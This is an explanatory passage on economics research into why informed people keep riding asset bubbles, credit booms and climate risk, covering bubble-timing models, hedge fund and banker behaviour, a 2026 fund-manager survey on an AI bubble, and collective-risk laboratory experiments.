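The hazard rate depends on what the other traders do. Suppose that all of them notice the overpricing within four years, that the bubble bursts once half have sold, and that every possible starting date seems about equally likely. In equilibrium, each trader then waits about four and a half months after noticing before selling. Half of them notice within two years, so the bubble bursts about 2.4 years after the overpricing began. By then the overpricing makes up 30% of the price.

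Suppose a trader notices the bubble today. Since it has not burst, it must be less than 2.4 years old, so it will burst within the next 2.4 years. Every moment in that period is equally likely, so the hazard rate is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. That is below her limit of 0.5, so she stays. If the bubble has not burst after four and a half months, it must burst within the next two years. The hazard rate is then 0.5, so she sells.

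A trader's result depends on her place in the order in which traders notice the bubble, which she does not know. The first to notice sells two years too soon, and the one in the middle sells at the top. When the bubble bursts, about 10% of the traders know about it but are still waiting to sell, and another 40% have not noticed it. Both groups lose 30%, so an outsider could not tell from their losses alone which traders had known.

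The bubble grows larger if the traders notice at more widely scattered times. The table keeps the other figures the same.

| Time until all traders have noticed (η) | Each trader's wait after noticing | Age of the bubble when it bursts | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 month | 1.1 years | 15% |
| 4 years | 4.5 months | 2.4 years | 30% |
| 6 years | 12 months | 4.0 years | 45% |
| 8 years | 25 months | 6.1 years | 60% |

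Abreu and Brunnermeier's general formula for the size of the fall is

β* = (g − r)(1 − e^(−λκη))/λ

where λ (lambda) is the chance per year that a justified boom turns into a bubble. When λ is small, as in the table, this is close to (g − r)κη.

The professionals may even play no part in the crash. Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that the bubble bursts for outside reasons once it reaches some maximum size. If that maximum were half the price, the traders in the last row would never burst the bubble themselves. By the end, about 58% of them would know about it, more than enough to burst it if they all sold, but only about 42% would have sold.

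Standard theory rules out such a bubble by reasoning backwards. If everyone knew when it had to end, each trader would want to sell just before that date, then just before the others did, and so on back to the beginning. The argument fails here because the bubble never becomes common knowledge. In the four-year example, half the traders know about it after two years. But it would take four years for half of them to know that half of them knew, and the bubble bursts well before that.

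The traders do not want to solve this problem. They profit from the enthusiasts, and if they all noticed the overpricing on the same day, it would end at once and none of them would profit. Abreu and Brunnermeier therefore call the lack of synchronization a blessing from the traders' point of view. The five firms, by contrast, would all have been better off with a pact.

Reputational herding would keep a trader in for longer still. If being out of a rising market costs a manager the equivalent of k a year in reputation, the limit becomes (g − r + k)/β. A k of 5 percentage points would raise it from 0.5 to 0.67 in the example. (Abreu and Brunnermeier mention this extension in a footnote, where k has a minus sign that looks like a slip.)

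The model's weakest assumption is probably that traders can't detect one another's sales before the crash. In a real market, heavy selling lowers the price, and others can see it. Abreu and Brunnermeier admit that if the price responded to sales in a perfectly predictable way, traders could work out when the overpricing began. They believed that their main results would hold if prices were noisier, but they did not prove it. They also assumed a supply of enthusiasts who keep buying, and left it to psychologists and other economists to explain them.

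### Why minor news can end a bubble

A date known in advance doesn't help traders coordinate their selling. Abreu and Brunnermeier's example is Friday, April 13, 2001. Anyone who expected a mass sale that day would try to sell on Thursday, and others would try to sell before that. An unexpected public event can coordinate them because nobody can sell ahead of it. If traders expect one another to sell when a surprise announcement comes, each should sell, even if the announcement contains no information about what the shares are worth.

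In Abreu and Brunnermeier's version, only traders who have known about the bubble for some time watch for such events. Suppose again that half of the traders must sell to burst it. If an event comes when 60% are watching, they sell, and the bubble bursts sooner than it otherwise would have. If only 40% are watching, their sales don't burst it, and they learn that the bubble is younger than they feared. They buy back in, and so do those who had sold before the event. For a while, nobody has a reason to sell, and the bubble is less likely to burst than it was before the event.

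A sudden fall in the price can also serve as the signal, but acting on it is risky. A trader who sells after a 10% drop has to buy back at the old price if the drop proves temporary. So only those who have known about the bubble for a long time will sell, and the market may collapse or rebound.

This would explain why crashes often seem out of proportion to the news that sets them off. The news works like the student's remark about the late instructor. But one cannot tell from the theory which news will have this effect. Abreu and Brunnermeier thought the kind of news that matters changes with fashion. They noted that trade figures drove the market in the 1980s and Alan Greenspan's statements did in the late 1990s. The same model also has an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the news. The idea is therefore hard to test, because one can nearly always find some news that came just before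 a crash.

### What hedge funds did in the technology bubble

Brunnermeier and Nagel followed 53 hedge fund managers from 1998 to 2000, using the quarterly reports in which large investors must disclose their stock holdings to the American regulator. They took the managers' names from lists published before 1998 so that later failures such as Tiger would stay in the sample. They defined technology stocks as the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in value in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half of the gain by the end of that year.

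The managers kept a larger share of their stock holdings in technology than an investor who held the whole market would have. Between July and September 1999, they raised that share from 16% to 29%, while technology's share of the market rose from 14% to 17%. At the peak in March 2000, technology made up 31% of their holdings and 21% of the market.

The increase in 1999 was well timed, because technology stocks nearly doubled over the next five months. Under Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule, a trader who expected growth like that to continue and a burst to cost her 60% would stay invested even if she put the chance of a burst at about one in five each month.

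The reports leave out short positions, which could have offset these holdings. Brunnermeier and Nagel therefore checked how the funds' monthly returns moved with technology stocks. Funds run by the five largest managers performed as if technology made up 49% of their net stock holdings, so their short positions had not removed the exposure. Even funds that specialized in short selling began betting against technology in particular only after July 1999, and they held only about 0.3% of all hedge fund assets.

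The evidence so far would also fit managers who believed in the new economy like everyone else. Brunnermeier and Nagel's evidence that they knew about the bubble comes from when they sold. On average, hedge funds owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and less after that. A portfolio that copied their technology holdings would have beaten similar stocks by about 4.5% in the following quarter and 2.7% in the one after. Copying their other holdings would have brought no clear advantage.

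This is decent evidence that the managers were skilled, but weaker evidence that they believed technology stocks were overpriced. A manager who thought the stocks were fairly priced overall, but who was good at telling strong companies from weak ones, could have produced the same record. The study covers only 12 quarters, and the 4.5% figure is significant only at the 10% level. Brunnermeier and Nagel compared their work to a clinical study and did not present it as a formal test of the theory. The managers also did not rush out of technology stocks as a group when the sector peaked.

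The crash was also less sudden than the one in the model. Of the technology stocks that peaked in 1999 or 2000, 285 peaked in the first quarter of 2000, but 207 had peaked in the quarter before and 198 peaked in the third quarter of 2000. Managers could therefore sell stocks that were about to fall and buy others that were still rising, and many seem to have done so. Druckenmiller's image of a last inning describes the Nasdaq index better than it describes individual stocks.

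The funds in the study owned only about 0.3% of American shares, so they could not have stopped the bubble alone. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011), which covers a much wider group of investors, shows that institutions bought more of the newly issued technology stock than individuals did between 1997 and March 2000. In March 2000 many kinds of institution sold at once, while individuals, especially customers of discount brokers, bought faster than before. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model predicts a joint exit of this kind at the enthusiasts' expense, but the same pattern would appear if professionals had understood bad news sooner than amateurs.

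Some economists, including Pastor and Veronesi in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, have questioned whether technology stocks were overpriced at all. If prices were reasonable given what people knew at the time, a fund that bought these stocks in 1999 was taking an ordinary risk, and its sales in 2000 show only that its managers changed their minds quickly.

### Hoare's Bank and the South Sea bubble

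Hedge fund managers have clients, so it is hard to tell how much of their behavior came from wanting to ride the bubble and how much from fearing Robertson's fate. *Riding the South Sea Bubble* (Temin and Voth, 2004) examines a case without that complication, the day-by-day trading of South Sea Company shares by Hoare's Bank, a young London bank. The South Sea Company was a British trading company that took over much of the government's debt, and its shares soared and then collapsed in 1720.

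Temin and Voth argued that the bank knew a bubble was in progress, bought the stock anyway and made a profit. The bank could have bet against the bubble by selling short, and it had no conflict between managers and outside investors of the kind that Shleifer and Vishny described. Temin and Voth concluded that informed investors may prefer to ride a bubble when they can predict the mood of other buyers, and may bet against it only when some event leads them to act together.

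This case shows more clearly than Tiger or Quantum why people take part in what they expect to end badly, because career risk was not a factor. But the study covers only one bank, which made a profit, and others who tried to time the same bubble did not. Isaac Newton sold his South Sea shares in April 1720 at a profit of £3,500. He later bought more shares, and by the end he had lost £20,000.

Thomas Guy finished selling at about the time Newton began to buy again. According to Financial History (2018), Guy sold at an average price of £420, about half the later peak, and still made a large profit. He also lost a substantial sum on options he had sold, because he had to buy shares at higher prices to deliver them, but these losses were only a fraction of his gains. An investor doesn't have to suffer for selling early if he is using his own money and is content with his profit.

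Borrowers did much worse. Braggion's *Credit Provision and Stock Trading* uses every recorded trade in the shares of three major British companies during the bubble. People who had taken out loans tended to buy after prices had risen and sell after they had fallen. They also signed up for new issues of overpriced shares and lost heavily. Some of them may have thought they were doing what Hoare's was doing, but we can't tell from their trades, because an investor who recognized the bubble and timed it badly would leave the same record as one who never recognized it.

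### Fund managers and the AI boom in 2026

Surveys are better evidence of what investors believed than trading records, which show only what they did. Every month Bank of America asks fund managers around the world what worries them and how they have invested. In November 2026 it surveyed 169 managers responsible for $461 billion, as John (2026) reported in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*.

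An AI bubble was the most common answer to a question about the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. It received 34% of the answers, according to EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk* (2026). Kommersant's *Bank of America* (2026) gives most of the October figures for comparison. In the table, "hyperscalers" are the giant cloud computing companies building AI data centers. The "net overweight" is the percentage of managers who hold more of something than their benchmark suggests, minus the percentage who hold less.

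| Bank of America survey, 2026 | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Name an AI bubble as the biggest tail risk | 23% | 34% |
| Expect a hyperscaler to cut investment within six months | 30% | 52% |
| Net overweight in technology stocks | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares as a whole | 44% | 41% |
| Average share of assets in cash | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The technology figure had its largest one-month fall since June 2006. As more managers worried about an AI bubble, fewer favored the stocks its collapse would hit hardest. But managers were still overweight in technology, and bets on semiconductor companies remained the most crowded trade. They also mostly stayed in the stock market, holding even less cash than before, and only 3% predicted a recession. Bank of America's strategists called the cash level "uber-low" and saw too little fear to recommend buying, according to *Fund Managers Cut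 Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026).

The 34% of managers who named an AI bubble as the worst tail risk may still have thought a crash improbable. Under Abreu and Brunnermeier's rule, even a manager who thinks a crash fairly likely may be right to stay in the market. The published figures are also totals, so they don't show whether the worried managers were the ones who sold. Perhaps the worried third had already cut back, and the rest kept the average up.

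The timing also fits more than one explanation. Technology stocks had fallen sharply in the weeks before the survey, amid fears that spending on data centers would slow after the American midterm elections. The elections were a public event that every manager was watching, which may have helped them sell together. But lower spending would also reduce the profits of chipmakers and their suppliers, which is a good reason to sell whatever others do. Some managers may also have been reacting to falling prices.

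The survey does show that these investors can leave partially, whereas those in the model must either leave or stay. A manager who is nervous about AI can move into other shares or bonds, stay close to her competitors, and go back if prices recover. To find out how far her fears guided her, one would need to match her survey answers to her trades. Brunnermeier and Nagel had the trades of 53 managers but not their stated beliefs, and Bank of America's published totals don't link answers to trades.

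## The credit crisis: did the bankers know?, 2007–2014

After the American housing market collapsed, many people assumed that bankers had seen the disaster coming. Banks had bundled mortgages into securities and sold them to investors, a practice called securitization. This helped finance a boom in which house prices in twenty large metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, before falling by more than 30%. Bear Stearns had to sell itself to a rival in March 2008, and Lehman Brothers went bankrupt that September. Bankers had good reason to say afterwards that the crash had surprised them, so economists looked at what the bankers had done with their own houses and shares.

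### Chuck Prince's remark

People who think the bankers knew often quote Chuck Prince of Citigroup. In July 2007 he told the *Financial Times* that "things will be complicated" when the music stopped, but that while it was still playing, "you've got to get up and dance." He added that Citigroup was still dancing.

Prince was talking about loans for buyouts, in which investors buy a company mostly with borrowed money. Citigroup was one of the biggest lenders for these deals, and he denied that it was pulling back. According to Time, he said the buyout boom would end at some point, but he thought there was too much money around for the trouble in subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit, to disrupt it. The subprime trouble ended up doing Citigroup the most harm.

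A writer at Time thought the remark explained rather elegantly why bubbles last, since even a worried bank would be crazy to give up a year or more of fees when it couldn't know when the bubble would end. This is close to the exit-timing rule for investors who ride a bubble, but a bank can't leave as easily as a hedge fund that owns shares. Once a bank has promised a buyout loan, it must find investors to take the debt or keep the debt itself. Two weeks after the interview, banks gave up trying to sell about $20 billion of debt for the buyouts of Chrysler and Alliance Boots, according to Naked Capitalism's *Financial Times on State of LBO Finance* (2007).

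That October, Citigroup expected to lose $1.4 billion on buyout loans and $1.3 billion on subprime securities it was holding for later deals (Calculated Risk, 2007). Prince lost his job in November, after new write-downs that CNNMoney put at $11 billion.

In April 2010 Prince appeared before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Naked Capitalism, he said he could not have told his bankers that Citigroup would stay out of such deals "and expect to have any people left." He also said he had asked regulators to curb the risk-taking across the industry. Bill Thomas, the commission's vice-chairman, compared him to a lemming. Naked Capitalism asked for evidence that Prince had made the request to regulators. If he did, the request fits either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance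 game, as the hockey players' helmet vote did.

Prince told the same hearing that Citigroup's managers "did not foresee what lay before us" and that he had lost the great majority of his net worth, according to The Irish Times (2010). This can be consistent with his story about the regulators, because he said his remark about dancing concerned buyout loans, not mortgages. He could have worried about buyout loans and still missed the larger risk in mortgages.

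Some older evidence supports him. The FCIC (2010) quoted minutes of a 2007 supervisors' meeting, according to which senior management "did not fully appreciate" the market risk of the buyout loans or of the mortgage-related securities the bank had kept.

### Three explanations and how to tell them apart

Bankers may have foreseen the crash and kept lending because they would collect their pay before it came, or because they expected the government to rescue them if they all failed together. Or they may not have foreseen it. All three explanations would lead to the same lending, so the loans alone can't show which is right.

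Bankers' private spending is better evidence of what they expected than their conduct at work. A mortgage trader was not paid to buy a second house in 2005, and a rescue of his bank would do little for the price of that house. If he expected a crash, he had good reason not to buy.

### What securitization staff did with their own homes

Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, used property records to see whether such traders had held back. They took 400 names from the registration list for the securitization industry's main conference in early 2006, with extra names from the firms at the center of the crisis. Most were middle managers, such as vice presidents and managing directors, and many priced or traded mortgage securities.

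Cheng and colleagues compared the securitization staff with 400 stock analysts who did not follow homebuilders, and with 400 lawyers of similar age and location who did not practice real estate law. The analysts are the better comparison because they worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. If the securitization staff had bought houses only because they had large bonuses to spend, the analysts should have bought houses in much the same way.

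People often buy a first home because of their age or family, so the comparison focuses on purchases of second homes and moves to more expensive homes. The table shows transactions per 100 homeowners.

| Transaction and year | Securitization staff | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a dearer one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
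| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

If the securitization staff had expected a crash, they should have bought less and sold more than the analysts and lawyers. In 2005 they bought more and sold less. Their purchases that year differed significantly from the analysts' but not from the lawyers'. In Southern California, where the boom and bust were much larger than in New York, the gap in purchases between the staff and the analysts was even wider, but that result comes from only 52 people.

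Some of the securitization staff might have been trying to profit from the housing bubble by selling before it burst, but if so, they did it badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results from 2000 to 2010 with what that person would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. All three groups did worse by trading, and the securitization staff did 2.7 percentage points worse than the analysts. The securitization staff sold slightly more homes than the analysts in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales came mostly from people who had lost their jobs.

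The securitization staff did not shift the risk to their lenders either. Typical buyers in all three groups borrowed about 80% of the price, and the securitization staff were no more inclined than the analysts to buy in states where lenders find it hard to pursue a defaulter's other assets.

People who created and sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse with their own homes than people who bought them. This counts against the theory that the sellers were knowingly unloading bad securities before a crash. Lawsuits have uncovered emails in which people in the business called these securities garbage, but someone can think a product is bad without expecting house prices to fall nationwide.

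Cheng and colleagues couldn't see anyone's full finances, so some of the staff may have bet against housing in another way, although that was difficult and expensive. The results are also averages, which would hardly have changed if 20 of the 400 had expected a crash and acted on it. But the study is good evidence that the typical mortgage specialist did not expect a crash.

### What bank chiefs did with their shares

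Middle managers may have known less than the people who ran the banks. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) examined the chief executives of 95 American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held $35.6 million of shares and options in his own bank, more than eight times his annual pay.

The chief executives mostly kept their shares. More than three-quarters reported no sales between then and the end of 2008, and on average they sold about 2% of their holdings in a typical quarter. They could have protected themselves without selling by buying contracts that pay out when a share falls. American law requires executives to report such contracts, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found none.

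The average chief executive lost $31.5 million on shares that had been worth $61.5 million. The median loss was $5.1 million, because a few very large holdings raised the average. James Cayne of Bear Stearns had over $1 billion in shares and options, and Richard Fuld of Lehman had over $900 million.

A chief executive who sells heavily may alarm investors or face a lawsuit for insider trading, so the shares he keeps are weaker evidence of his beliefs than a trader's new house is. But most of these chief executives could have sold many shares without falling below any minimum their bank set. Those minimums were typically three to five times salary, while the median chief executive owned shares worth more than 25 times his salary.

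Fahlenbrach and Stulz also found no evidence that banks did better when their chiefs had more to lose, and if anything these banks did worse. A fairly large increase in a chief's stake (one standard deviation) was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008, although this result is significant only at the 10% level. Large cash bonuses and options did not predict worse returns once other differences between the banks were taken into account. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the chiefs had taken risks they thought would be good for shareholders. They allowed that some chiefs may have pursued growth because they feared for their jobs, which would be a case of career risk.

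### What executives had already cashed out

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, objected that the losses of 2008 did not show how the executives had done overall. They added up what the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman had taken out since 2000. The figures are in millions of January 2009 dollars and exclude salaries.

| Top five executives, 2000–2008 | Bear Stearns | Lehman |
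|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses | 327 | 164 |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options | 1,106 | 850 |
| Value of what they still held after the collapse | 29 | 0 |
| Total | 1,462 | 1,014 |
| Value of their holdings in 2000 | 798 | 601 |
| Gain over the period | 664 | 413 |

Cayne and Fuld each lost more than $900 million from the peak value of their shares, yet both teams came out far ahead over the whole period. Neither firm had the right to reclaim bonuses paid on profits that later vanished. Shareholders who held on from 2000 to 2008 lost most of their money.

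The two studies agree more than this suggests. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives did not foresee the 2008 collapse, since they could have sold many more shares in 2007 than they did. The yearly figures in their study support this, because executives who expected a crash would hardly have slowed their sales as it approached. The Bear Stearns team sold about $318 million of shares in 2003, but only $46 million in 2006 and $48 million in 2007. Lehman's team sold about $170 million in 2005 and $116 million in 2007.

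The dispute is about incentives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz say that one can't blame chief executives' incentives for the crisis, because banks whose chief executives had the most to lose did no better. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that executives could profit from short-term results even if they were raising the risk of a disaster at some unknown date. Bhagat and Bolton, in *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform* (2011), call this second view the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis".

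Suppose a cautious bank would pay an executive 10 a year for eight years, or 80 in all. A risky bank pays her 30 a year until it collapses, and the collapse costs her 100. If it collapses after eight years, she ends up with 140, so her large loss at the end doesn't prove the risk was bad for her. If it collapses after three years, she ends up with −10. She does better at the risky bank only if it lasts more than six years.

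We don't know what the Bear Stearns and Lehman executives would have earned at more cautious firms, so their gains don't prove that taking the risks left them better off. This group is also just ten people at two firms that failed, while Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied 95 banks. The evidence does count against the stronger claim that executives knew roughly when the crash would come and stayed to collect their pay, but executives who were taken by surprise could still have had bad incentives.

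### Failing together

Bankers might also stay in a risky business because they expect a rescue. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It becomes collective when the rescue comes only if many banks need it. In *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (2012), Emmanuel Farhi and Jean Tirole showed why each bank's best choice may then depend on what the others do.

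Banks in their model can earn more by paying for long-term investments with short-term loans, but this leaves them short of cash in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates. A cut harms the rest of the economy about as much whether it helps one bank or fifty, so it is worth making only when many banks are in trouble.

Suppose there are ten banks. A rate cut costs the economy 150, and each bank failure it prevents would have cost 40, so the central bank will cut rates if at least four banks are about to fail. A bank that relies on short-term loans earns an extra 5 in a normal year. The chance of a crisis is 10%, and in a crisis such a bank loses 100 without a rate cut or 20 with one.

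If only one bank takes the risk, it can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 = −5.5, so it should stay cautious. If at least three others are taking the same risk, it can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 20 = +2.5, so it should join them. Universal caution and universal risk-taking are both equilibria, as in the assurance game, but here the banks prefer the risky one because the public pays for much of the damage. A bank that fails for reasons of its own gets no help, so each bank has a reason to take the same kind of risk as its rivals.

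A banker who expects a rescue will also accept more risk. The extra profit is worthwhile up to a 20% chance of a crisis, compared with about 5% without a rescue. A banker who thinks the chance is 15% will therefore take the risk if other bankers do, but not alone.

A central bank's promise not to step in does little good, because banks know in advance that once a crisis comes, a rescue will do less damage than letting them fail. Farhi and Tirole therefore wanted regulators to limit the risks beforehand.

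Their theory fits the decisions of banks better than what happened to the people who ran them. The American government put $45 billion into Citigroup but ended up owning a third of the company, and the shares were still worth only a few dollars each when the crisis eased. Prince had already lost his job. Lehman got no rescue at all. A chief who had counted on the government to protect his own shares would have been badly wrong, but he would have held on to them just like a chief who saw no danger, so the study of bank chiefs can't distinguish the two. The home purchases are more helpful, because nobody could expect a bank rescue to cover a trader's losses on a second house.

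### When denial spreads

If most bankers did not foresee the crash, they may have made an honest mistake, or they may have avoided thinking about something unpleasant. Kay preferred the second explanation in *Bankers, like gangs, just get carried away*. He thought the bankers did not ask questions whose answers they did not want, though they were not necessarily liars or fools. He also thought Prince's shareholders, directors and staff would have removed him if he had pulled Citigroup back.

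Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink: Collective Delusions in Organizations and Markets* (2013) models when such denial should spread. People in the model care about the future and also feel dread while they wait for it. When bad news arrives, a person can face it and make better decisions, or ignore it and feel better for now. Which option is more attractive depends on what her colleagues do.

Suppose a banker owns a stake in her bank that she can't easily sell, and she receives bad news about mortgages. If she faces the news, she can correct her own decisions, which is worth 10 to her, but she will suffer dread equal to a quarter of the loss she expects on her stake. If her colleagues face the news, they stop lending and she expects to lose 20. Her dread would be 5, which is less than the 10 she gains, so she faces the news too. If they ignore it and keep lending, she expects to lose 80. Her dread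 would then be 20, so she ignores it too.

The result reverses when other people's optimism helps. At a struggling company, for example, hopeful employees who work harder may partly save it. An employee whose coworkers are in denial therefore has less to dread, which makes it easier for her to be realistic.

| Effect of colleagues' denial | If colleagues face the news | If colleagues deny it |
|---|---|---|
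| It makes her loss worse | Loss 20, dread 5: she faces it | Loss 80, dread 20: she denies it |
| It makes her loss smaller | Loss 80, dread 20: she denies it | Loss 20, dread 5: she faces it |

In the first row, everyone may be realistic or everyone may be in denial. In the second, each person's denial makes it easier for the rest to be realistic, which limits how far denial spreads. Bénabou called the harmful case "mutually assured delusion". Hardin had suggested that people deny a truth when they can gain by denying it, and Bénabou's model adds that other people's denial can make denial more or less tempting.

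Denial should therefore be strongest among people who can't escape the results of their colleagues' mistakes. An investor who can sell, or even bet on a crash, has less to dread and more to gain from seeing the risks clearly. In a company, denial should spread mainly from the top, because employees depend more on their boss's decisions than the boss depends on any one employee's. A company may also sincerely promise in good times to listen to critics, then silence them when bad news comes, because critics make the news harder to ignore.

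Denial would be harder to detect than reputational herding, because even an anonymous survey would find few doubts among people who had persuaded themselves that all was well.

The home purchases fit Bénabou's model, although they don't prove it. Securitization staff at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis did 6.7 percentage points worse with their own homes than staff at the firms whose shares did best. Shared denial could explain this, but so could a shared honest mistake, since colleagues see the same data and use the same models. Cheng and colleagues say their tests can't distinguish between the possible reasons for missing the crash.

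### What staying in shows about belief

Even if many bankers had expected a crash, we could not have identified them by looking at who stayed. Suppose that 30% of bankers expected one, and that 80% of these stayed anyway because of their pay, their careers or the hope of getting out in time. Suppose also that 95% of the other bankers stayed. Then 27% of those who stayed expected a crash, close to the 30% among all bankers, compared with 63% of those who left.

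Continuing with a dangerous activity therefore doesn't show whether someone privately expects a disaster or thinks the activity is safe. Leaving is better evidence of what someone believes, and so are private purchases like the ones Cheng and colleagues studied. But a trader who expects house prices to fall can rent, while someone who expects a disaster that nobody can escape may have nothing useful to sell. Researchers studying that kind of hazard have to rely more on asking people directly, as surveys of AI researchers do.

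## Climate change: wide concern and little action, 2008–2026

Most people say they believe in climate change and want more done about it, yet greenhouse gas concentrations in the atmosphere are still rising. Researchers have surveyed very large numbers of people about what they believe, what they do and what they think others would do. They have also simulated small disasters in the laboratory, with real money at stake, to see who would pay to prevent them.

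### How well belief predicts conduct

*Meta-analyses of the determinants and outcomes of belief in climate change* (Hornsey, Harris and colleagues, 2016) combined 171 academic studies and 25 polls from 56 countries. The table shows the average correlation between believing that climate change is real and each kind of support for action. A correlation of 0 means no connection, and 1 means a perfect one.

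| Kind of support | Correlation with belief |
|---|---|
| Putting the environment before the economy | 0.38 |
| Supporting climate policies in general | 0.32 |
| Intending to act in private life, for example by saving energy | 0.32 |
| Intending to act in public, for example by signing a petition | 0.25 |
| Supporting a carbon tax or emissions trading | 0.21 |
| Acting in public | 0.19 |
| Acting in private life | 0.17 |

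The connection between belief and action weakens as the question becomes more concrete and the action requires more of the respondent. Belief's correlation with private behavior is 0.17, which means it accounts for about 3% of the variation. If both followed a bell curve, 56% of people with above-median belief would also be above the median in green behavior, compared with 44% of people with below-median belief. People's choice of political party predicted their belief (0.30) much better than their belief predicted their behavior. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, which covers 63 countries, shows a similar decline. Belief in climate change averaged 85.7%, support for climate policies 72.2%, and willingness to share climate information on social media 56.9%.

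The measured link between belief in climate change and action is weak partly because, in most of the studies that Hornsey and colleagues collected, people were asked whether the climate is changing, not whether humans are responsible. Someone who thinks the warming is natural has no particular reason to drive less. When people were asked about human causes, their belief was more closely connected with public action and with support for a carbon tax. Hornsey and colleagues also left out measures of how dangerous people think climate change is, because these presuppose belief in it, so their figures don't measure how far fear of a disaster changes what people do.

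In *Believing in climate change, but not behaving sustainably?* (2018), Hall, Lewis and Ellsworth followed 600 American adults for a year and grouped them as skeptical, cautiously worried or highly concerned. The highly concerned were the most supportive of government climate policy. The skeptics opposed it but reported the most green behavior of their own, including recycling, taking public transport and reusing shopping bags, according to Pacific Standard's *On Climate Change, a Disconnect Between Attitudes and Behavior*.

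The result has more ordinary explanations than hypocrisy. People take the bus and reuse bags to save money, whatever they think about the climate. A worried person may also reason that one more car makes no difference, while a law covering every car would. The hockey players took the same position when they skated without helmets but wanted a rule requiring them.

All these studies depend heavily on self-reports. Kim, Eom and colleagues (2024) noted that much of environmental psychology measures support for green action this way and has little evidence about actual conduct. Respondents may also exaggerate their beliefs. *Current surveys may underestimate climate change skepticism* tested this in Germany and the United States with list experiments, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half of them get a list with one extra, sensitive statement. The difference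 between the two groups' averages shows how many people agree with that statement, without anyone having to admit it. If some people who claim to believe in climate change privately doubt it, that doubt would explain their conduct.

People's beliefs may also follow from what they do. In a study of 13,918 New Zealanders, Mala found partial support for the idea that belief and personal action each predict the other a year later.

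### Paying to prevent a disaster in the laboratory

Manfred Milinski and colleagues used real money instead of relying on self-report. In *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008), they put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared climate account. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20, half of each player's money. If the group reached the target, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, the players lost everything they had left with a probability they had known from the start: 90% for some groups, 50% for others and 10% for the rest.

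| Chance of losing everything if the group fails | Each player keeps if all pay €20 | Each player can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, protection would have cost the players more than it was worth. At 50%, paying for it made no difference on average. Only the groups that faced a 90% risk had a clear interest in reaching the target, and half of them narrowly missed it.

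Even at a 90% risk, a player can have good reason to give nothing. Suppose she can pay either €20 or nothing. If the other five will reach €120 without her, she keeps €40 by paying nothing and €20 by paying. If the group will fail even with her money, she has a 10% chance of keeping what she has left, which is worth an expected €4 if she pays nothing and €2 if she pays. Paying is better only if her €20 determines whether the group reaches €120, because she then keeps €20 instead of an expected €4.

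Now suppose she thinks there is a 30% chance that her money is decisive, a 20% chance that the others will manage without her and a 50% chance that the group will fail either way. She can then expect

- 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.5 × 2 = €11.00 if she pays
- 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.5 × 4 = €11.20 if she doesn't.

So she keeps her money. In general, paying is worthwhile only if the chance of being decisive is more than one in nine higher than the chance that the others will manage alone. A player who is nearly sure that the group will fail gives nothing, and she does so because she expects the disaster. (In the real game, players could watch one another for ten rounds and adjust, so their choices were less stark than this.)

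*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a later game of this kind in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages made no difference to genuine free riders, but they helped cooperative players keep investing when the group had fallen behind.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

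Milinski's players knew exactly how much they had to pay, whereas governments don't know how much warming would set off a catastrophe. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether this uncertainty matters, with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and another ten at €1. The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions, and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

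In some groups the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, and a spinning wheel determined the amount at the end. This uncertainty did not make groups less likely to reach the threshold when players knew what it was. Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 reached it, including all ten that did not know the size of the loss. In each of the two groups that failed, one player bought far fewer chips than he or she had pledged.

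In the other 20 groups, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. None avoided the loss. Sixteen bought so few chips that the loss was certain, and the other four faced a risk of at least 80%. When only the threshold was uncertain, groups on average proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged about 158 and bought 77.

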